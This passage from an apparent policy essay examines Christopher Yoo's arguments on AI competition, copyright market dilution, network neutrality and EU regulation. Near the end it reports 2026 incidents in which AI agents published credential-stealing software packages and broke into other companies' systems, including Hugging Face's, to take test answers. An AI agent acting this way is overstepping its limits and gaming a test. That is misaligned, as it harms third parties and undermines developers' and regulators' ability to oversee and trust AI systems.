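Mehta settled the wording of the judgment in a second opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of December 5, and both sides appealed. Google wants the monopoly finding reversed, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers defend that finding but object to the payments, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports.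 The states complain that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* makes much the same criticism and notes that the payments total tens of billions of dollars a year. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeal was still pending at the start of that month.

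### The case for acting earlier

Van der Veer and Bostoen (2024), in *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI*, from the same symposium as Yoo's article, set out the argument that careful, evidence-based assessment takes time and a market can close while courts wait for the evidence. After the iPhone appeared in 2007, several companies competed fiercely over mobile operating systems, and then one or two of them won. Google was dominant in search by the early 2000s, but the European investigation did not begin until 2010 and produced its first decision in 2017, when Google was already very hard to dislodge. The American case has also been slow, with an appeal pending six years after the complaint.

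They also question whether generative AI threatens the incumbents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have invested in AI startups and sell them the computing power they need. Free models such as Meta's Llama spare small companies the cost of building their own, but Meta could stop releasing them. One response would be to extend the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for only the largest platforms and so might leave startups room to grow.

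Van der Veer and Bostoen make this case but reject it for now. They would let companies compete and apply ordinary competition law if a problem appeared, which is close to Yoo's position. Later figures support both sides. OpenAI put its share of the US chatbot market at about 85% in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. A startup had beaten the incumbents, though Microsoft had paid for much of its growth. But the advocates of early action had feared a market this concentrated.

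In *Innovation or Infringement?*, Davies (2025) disagrees more sharply with Yoo. He examines dominant platforms that build AI into their existing products, as Meta did when it added an assistant to WhatsApp. Davies wants competition authorities on "high alert" for companies trying to secure an early advantage this way. He explains that a dominant company can break EU law even with a feature that improves its product, if the conduct departs from competition on the merits and can exclude rivals. Yoo's approach would require evidence that consumers are likely to lose in the end. That may be hard to show when WhatsApp users like the assistant and the rival that might have served them better has not yet grown.

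### Legal limits on training data

Public data can help newcomers only if they may lawfully use it. Yoo identifies copyright, privacy law (especially the EU's data protection regulation) and the law on access to computers as obstacles to such use.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, imposes criminal and civil liability on people who exceed their authorized access to a computer. Many websites let anyone read their pages but forbid scraping, or automated copying, in their terms of service. If breaking those terms counts as exceeding authorized access, a developer who scrapes the pages for training data could be committing a crime.

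Yoo notes that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court hinted that breaching a contractual limit on access does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but left the question open. A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a license plate in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not violated the act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it declined to say whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate or whether a contract can too.

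*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* dealt with scraping itself. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a preliminary order that let hiQ continue. It reasoned that a page anyone can view without a password probably has no gate restricting access. But the trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the two companies settled.

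Yoo writes that the ambiguity "potentially places a cloud" over any system trained on data scraped in breach of a site's terms. *hiQ* makes criminal liability fairly unlikely for scraping pages open to everyone, at least in the western states. Scraping pages behind a login remains risky, and a developer that has accepted a site's terms can still face a contract claim.

Copyright is the larger obstacle, because almost everything worth training on belongs to someone. American law permits some copying without permission under the doctrine of fair use. In 2024 Yoo reported that scholars generally thought training should qualify, though he acknowledged substantial arguments on the other side. If courts ruled that it does not, data would cost more, and he warned that liability for infringing outputs would hinder "disruptive business models". Large incumbents can absorb these costs more easily than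 startups, so a ruling against an AI company could protect incumbents such as Google.

### Does a flood of new books count as harm?

Courts weigh four factors in a fair use case: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. The familiar harm under the fourth factor is substitution, as when someone reads a pirated copy instead of buying the book.

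In May 2025 the US Copyright Office proposed a broader theory called market dilution. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-written romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model learned from. This would count against the developer even if no AI novel resembled any particular book. The Office conceded that this was "uncharted territory", a point the law professor Edward Lee stresses in *Why copyright dilution, endorsed by the Copyright Office’s Report* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

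The following month, two federal judges in San Francisco took opposite views of the theory, two days apart. Each case involved authors whose books a company had copied to train a language model. As Lee (2025) told a Senate committee, both judges considered the training highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. Both ruled for the company on training.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup saw no legal injury in the competition that might result from training AI on books. He observed that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to more competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from that. He treated Anthropic's library of pirated books as a separate matter and refused to excuse it. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

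Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can produce more books than a classroom of gifted writers. He described a technology that can generate "literally millions of secondary works", in a passage that Authors Alliance quotes in *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026). He doubted that AI novels would hurt sales of Agatha Christie but thought they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Meta won only because the authors had hardly argued market dilution. According to *From Input to Impact*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Ballard Spahr, any "meaningful evidence on market dilution" would have let their case continue. Chhabria's discussion of dilution was therefore dicta, remarks that did not decide the case and do not bind other courts.

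Yoo largely agrees with Alsup on this question but proposes his own rule. In the abstract of *Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026), he argues that a court should ask "what feature of the challenged use caused the asserted loss". The loss counts if it comes from protected expression or from the invasion of a market that copyright reserves to the owner, but not if the new works compete only through things copyright leaves free, such as genre, facts, or style "at a high level of abstraction". Under this rule, a court should not stop at whether the AI's output infringes, or count a loss merely because training helped to cause it.

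Suppose a model has memorized much of a detective novel and will print whole chapters on request. Some readers take the chapters instead of buying the book. They wanted the author's own sentences, which copyright protects, so the lost sales count, and they count for more if a million people do this.

Suppose a publisher uses a model trained on 10,000 detective novels to produce 500 new ones a month. None borrows a character, a scene or a distinctive plot from any earlier book. Sales for an established author fall by a third, and she can prove that the model couldn't have written detective fiction without novels like hers. Her loss weighs against fair use under the Copyright Office's theory but not under Yoo's rule, because her readers switched to books that share only unprotected ideas with hers, such as a murder in a country house. If 20 of the new books had reused her detective, she could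 count the sales she lost to those 20, though those losses would be difficult to separate from the rest.

The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), where it said that a savage parody, like a bad review, may destroy demand for a song without causing any harm that copyright recognizes. Lee would limit the fourth factor on constitutional grounds. In an essay he summarizes in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright dilution based on wholly non-infringing expression is unconstitutional* (2026), he argues that Congress may give authors rights only in their own writings, and that penalizing a developer for works that infringe nothing also violates the First Amendment.

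Licensing is harder for Yoo's rule to handle. Authors could argue that developers should have paid to train on their books, and that the unpaid fee is a loss. As Copyhype recounts, both judges refused to count it. Anyone who benefits from fair use could have paid for a license instead, so counting the lost fee would make the fourth factor favor the owner every time. Yoo would preserve claims based on "properly defined licensing markets", but the abstract does not say whether a market for training licenses is one of them. If it is, the detective novelist may have a claim.

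Chhabria defended the dilution theory mainly on the ground that copyright exists to encourage people to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he warned that companies were copying books to build a product that could "severely harm the market for the works being copied" and so weaken the reason to write more of them. On this view, a novelist who loses her readers will stop writing, whether she lost them to one pirated copy or to 10,000 lawful imitations. The Illusion of More's *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law* supports the theory but concedes that the industry's objection to it has some merit under traditional fair use analysis, and asks courts to take a new approach.

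Yoo answers that scale "may magnify an injury after a protected market has been identified" but cannot create a right where none existed. Copyright has never protected authors from losing readers to cheaper and faster competitors. If 100 lawful detective novels do an author no legal wrong, it is hard to say how many would.

That answer fits existing law better than dilution does. But photography ruined many portrait painters without copying their paintings, whereas the developer here copied every novel in full. An author could argue that her loss does come from protected expression, because the model writes saleable prose as a result of being trained on protected prose, even if the finished books copy nothing recognizable. Yoo's rule gives the result he wants only if courts look at what attracts readers to the new books and not at how the model learned to write them. The rule also does not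 address what happens to literature if Chhabria is right about incentives. Courts that followed Yoo would leave that problem to Congress, which could, for example, make AI developers pay into a fund for authors.

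## Lessons from internet regulation and comparisons with Europe and China

Yoo developed his fullest argument against early, detailed rules in the dispute over network neutrality, before he wrote about AI. In *Network Neutrality or Internet Innovation*, he explains that a neutrality rule makes internet providers carry data regardless of its source, content or application, or what the sender will pay. Under such a rule, a provider that also sells telephone service could not slow down a rival's internet calls. It also could not speed up everyone's internet calls at the expense of email, a restriction Yoo thought was a mistake.

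### The case against network neutrality

Yoo (2005), in *Beyond Network Neutrality*, proposed "network diversity" instead. Providers could build different kinds of network, and three might serve the same town: one for email and browsing, one with extra security for online shopping, and one for calls and other uses that cannot tolerate delay. If every network has to work the same way, providers can compete only on price and size, which favors the largest. Yoo thought policymakers should worry most about the "last mile", the connection into people's homes, because competition was weakest there.

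The first of his three premises is that nobody yet knows which design will serve users best. In *Keeping the Internet Neutral?* (Wu and Yoo, 2007), a published debate, Yoo calls the best architecture "impossible to foresee". Early users mostly sent email and read web pages, and hardly noticed a half-second delay, but the same delay can ruin a phone call.

The second premise is that a ban stops the experiments that would reveal the better design. Yoo (2009), in *Network Neutrality after Comcast*, imagines three providers that share a technical standard until one adopts a new one. If all customers prefer the new standard, the other providers will copy it. If none do, the provider that changed will lose business until it changes back. If only some do, both standards can survive. Yoo sees no reason in any of these cases for a regulator to insist on the old standard. But the example depends on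 customers being able to switch providers, and he concedes that last-mile broadband "has not to date been highly competitive". He hoped mobile networks would change that.

The third premise is that case-by-case enforcement can catch harm while stopping fewer good practices than a ban would. Yoo takes the method from competition law, which forbids outright the few practices that are almost always harmful and judges most others on their effects. Charging websites for faster delivery can help or hurt consumers, so he would allow it until someone proved harm. One drawback of this approach is that a startup could fail while it waits for a ruling.

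Tim Wu, the Columbia law professor who took the other side of the debate, thought Yoo underestimated how often incumbents block newcomers. A company that earns $30 a month from a telephone customer has a strong motive to block an internet service that offers calls for $5. Wu pointed out that providers in the United States, Mexico and elsewhere had blocked or wanted to block such services. Yoo replied that this would justify, at most, a narrow rule barring providers from blocking services that compete with their own.

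### The broadband comparison

*U.S. vs. European Broadband Deployment* (Yoo, 2014) used data mostly from 2011 and 2012 to compare two kinds of regulation. European regulators made established telephone companies lease their lines to newcomers at wholesale cost, while American regulators generally expected newcomers to build their own networks. Yoo argued that cheap leasing left European companies with little reason to build networks.

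| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Households that could get service of 25 megabits per second (Mbps) | 82% | 54% |
| Rural households that could get it | 48% | 12% |
| Coverage of fiber to the home | 23% | 12% |
| Coverage of 4G mobile service | 86% | 27% |
| Broadband investment per household | $562 | $244 |
| Average download speed at peak times | 15 Mbps | 19 Mbps |
| Share of the advertised speed delivered at peak times | 96% | 74% |

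American service was cheaper at speeds below 12 Mbps and more expensive above that. Yoo considered the higher prices largely justified because Americans used about 50% more data.

The coverage gap is large, but the data do not show how much of it regulation caused. Yoo's statistical analysis linked competition between separate networks to better coverage, and competition over leased lines to worse coverage. He thought such strong results were more convincing because the sample was small. Strong results from a small sample usually call for caution, because only large estimates reach statistical significance in such a sample, and those estimates tend to be exaggerated.

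Coverage also varied widely within Europe. The Netherlands reached 98% of households, well above the American figure, while Italy reached only 14%. Yoo's case studies suggest that much of the difference depended on whether a cable company competed with the telephone company. This supports his preference for rival networks, but many cable systems were built for television, long before regulators chose a broadband policy. In his acknowledgments, Yoo thanks Broadband for America, an industry-backed advocacy group, for funding the study.

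The figures are evidence about the effect of making companies share what they have built. For AI, they are more relevant to the order that Google share its search data with competitors than to a rule requiring developers to test their models for safety.

### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Neither of Yoo's 2024 essays on AI mentions network neutrality, and he is not known to have applied his argument about it to AI in any talk, interview or testimony. Linking the argument to AI is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for his competition article, in which he asks courts to leave room for untried business models.

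In 2007 Yoo thought "appropriate humility" about the future of technology was a reason to let network owners proceed, but in his 2024 disclosure essay he thought the unpredictability of AI was a reason to require testing after release. Both positions rely on observing what happens in practice. However, a testing requirement would apply to developers even if no one had shown that their products did harm, and Yoo asked for nothing similar from internet providers.

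Ex post enforcement works best when people can see the harm and someone can undo it. Customers soon notice if their internet provider blocks a website, as Yoo observed in 2009, but they may not notice if it only slows some traffic. In the case that gave his 2009 chapter its title, campaigners accused Comcast of secretly slowing file-sharing programs.

Harm from AI can be harder to see. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the European regulator. California requires developers to report the theft of an advanced model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if it causes death or injury. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may therefore miss the warnings.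 LawAI wants developers to report such events whether or not anyone is hurt. This duty would fit Yoo's approach fairly well, since it would give the regulator evidence without forbidding anything.

Irreversible harm is a more serious difficulty. An internet provider can stop blocking a website on the day it loses a case, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and damages are little use after an attack that kills thousands of people. People disagree about how likely AI is to cause harm on that scale. The International Center for Law & Economics worries instead about regulatory costs that may be irreversible, and recommends "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing laws and gathering evidence before imposing those costs. Yoo, an affiliate of the center, has not publicly adopted this position. It is persuasive for hiring software, where a bad rule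 could last for decades and a court can compensate a rejected applicant, but much less so for a model that could help someone spread a disease.

Yoo's framework could allow for the difference, because competition law bans a few practices outright. A supporter of his approach could leave most AI to case-by-case enforcement and still forbid the release of a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon.

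Ex post enforcement also requires the regulator to have legal authority before the harm occurs. Yoo welcomed the method the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, had used against Comcast, but noted that the company was challenging the agency's order. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the order because the agency had not shown that it had the power to issue it.

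### Did restraint serve the internet well?

John Yun's *The Folly of AI Regulation* (2024), a chapter published by George Mason University's law school, recommends that governments take the same "relatively restrained approach" to AI that they took when the internet first emerged, a lesson Yoo has not drawn for AI. Yun argues that a rule that succeeds against a particular harm can still leave society worse off if it slows innovation, and that early rules can displace better solutions from the market or protect incumbents from new competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds the same pattern as far back as the printing press and the elevator. People marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that entrench existing companies.

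Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, draws the opposite lesson from social media. In the university's *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes* (2025), he argues that platforms grew for nearly two decades with minimal oversight and contributed to a mental health crisis among teenagers, election interference and political polarization. By the time Congress took regulation seriously, the companies were rich enough to influence the result. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and first testified before Congress in 2018.

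Both accounts could be right, because restraint may have helped online shops and streaming services while letting social media do damage. The size of that damage is uncertain, and researchers still disagree about how much social media has harmed teenagers' mental health. Bartholomew's point about timing is stronger because it holds even if the harms were smaller than he thinks.

Social media is also a poor test of case-by-case enforcement. Since 1996, a federal law, Section 230, has protected platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Courts have therefore had few chances to impose the after-the-fact liability that Yoo favored for internet providers. Yun says he does not want existing law to treat AI more permissively, so his proposal differs from the protection social media companies have had.

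Like Yoo, Bartholomew also argues for experimentation, but he wants governments to do the experimenting. Congress would set minimum safeguards and let states try different rules beyond them, so that lawmakers can see which work. Companies that operate nationally would have to follow several sets of rules at once, and Bartholomew accepts that this is a real concern.

### European privacy law and Italy's ban on ChatGPT

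Yoo compares foreign AI rules almost entirely by looking at Europe. His research on China, according to his Silicon Flatirons profile, concerns competition enforcement and responses to big data, and he does not appear to have published anything on Chinese AI rules.

Yoo criticizes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal information, more directly than any other European law. In the disclosure essay, he writes that the GDPR's restrictions threaten to impede the development of generative AI. Developers need a legal basis for processing personal data, and Yoo expects most to argue that they have a "legitimate interest" in it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive material such as health records or political opinions. People can also ask to see, correct or erase data about themselves. Erasure is especially difficult for AI because a developer who deletes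 a person's name from a database cannot easily remove what a trained model has learned from it.

Yoo's example is Italy, whose data protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023. He writes that it restored the service on April 28 "without explanation", but the Associated Press story he cites is headlined "ChatGPT Back in Italy After Meeting Watchdog Demands". He also writes that the authority notified OpenAI in January 2024 that its video generator, Sora, was violating the GDPR. But the headline of the story he cites names ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not announce Sora until February. The authority opened an investigation into Sora in March, so Yoo seems to have merged two cases.

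The first error affects what the ban is evidence for. Judging by the headline, the regulator objected to particular practices in a product already on sale and let it return four weeks later, once the company had responded. That seems less arbitrary than banning a product and restoring it without giving a reason. Italians lost access to ChatGPT in the meantime, which is a real harm, but the episode looks more like the case-by-case enforcement Yoo recommended for the internet than his account suggests.

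### The AI Act

Yoo's competition article describes the December 2023 compromise version of the EU's AI Act. All general-purpose models would have to meet transparency requirements. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations would count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers would also have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. Yoo does not say whether the threshold is a good one. The final Act keeps it, but developers can try to rebut the presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk.

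Technology can outgrow a fixed threshold, which is the weakness Yoo saw in fixed rules for the internet. LawAI makes this criticism of California's similar threshold of 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build more dangerous models with less computing.

Yoo is not simply opposed to the Act. His disclosure essay cites the original proposal for the law in support of auditing after release.

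The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, examine models and order changes. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

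The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring software, were due to apply on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* attributes the proposal to delays in writing the technical standards that companies would follow. This partly supports Yoo's first premise, since lawmakers set a deadline before anyone had settled what compliance would involve. But the Parliament and national governments also used the amendments to add a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

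The Commission's first test of its new powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's in July. The Commission has questioned both developers. It was still assessing their replies on December 6 and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

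It is unclear whether the Act covers such attacks. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, major disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of test answers from a database fits none of these well if "property" means physical objects. LawAI says this problem arose because lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act also may not cover models that a developer never puts on the EU market, such as the prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

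Yoo could fairly cite this as an example of a rule written too early, since the list of harms did not clearly cover the first major case. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, but did not report the May incident. The Commission can still compel answers from both companies because lawmakers gave it that power before the attacks.
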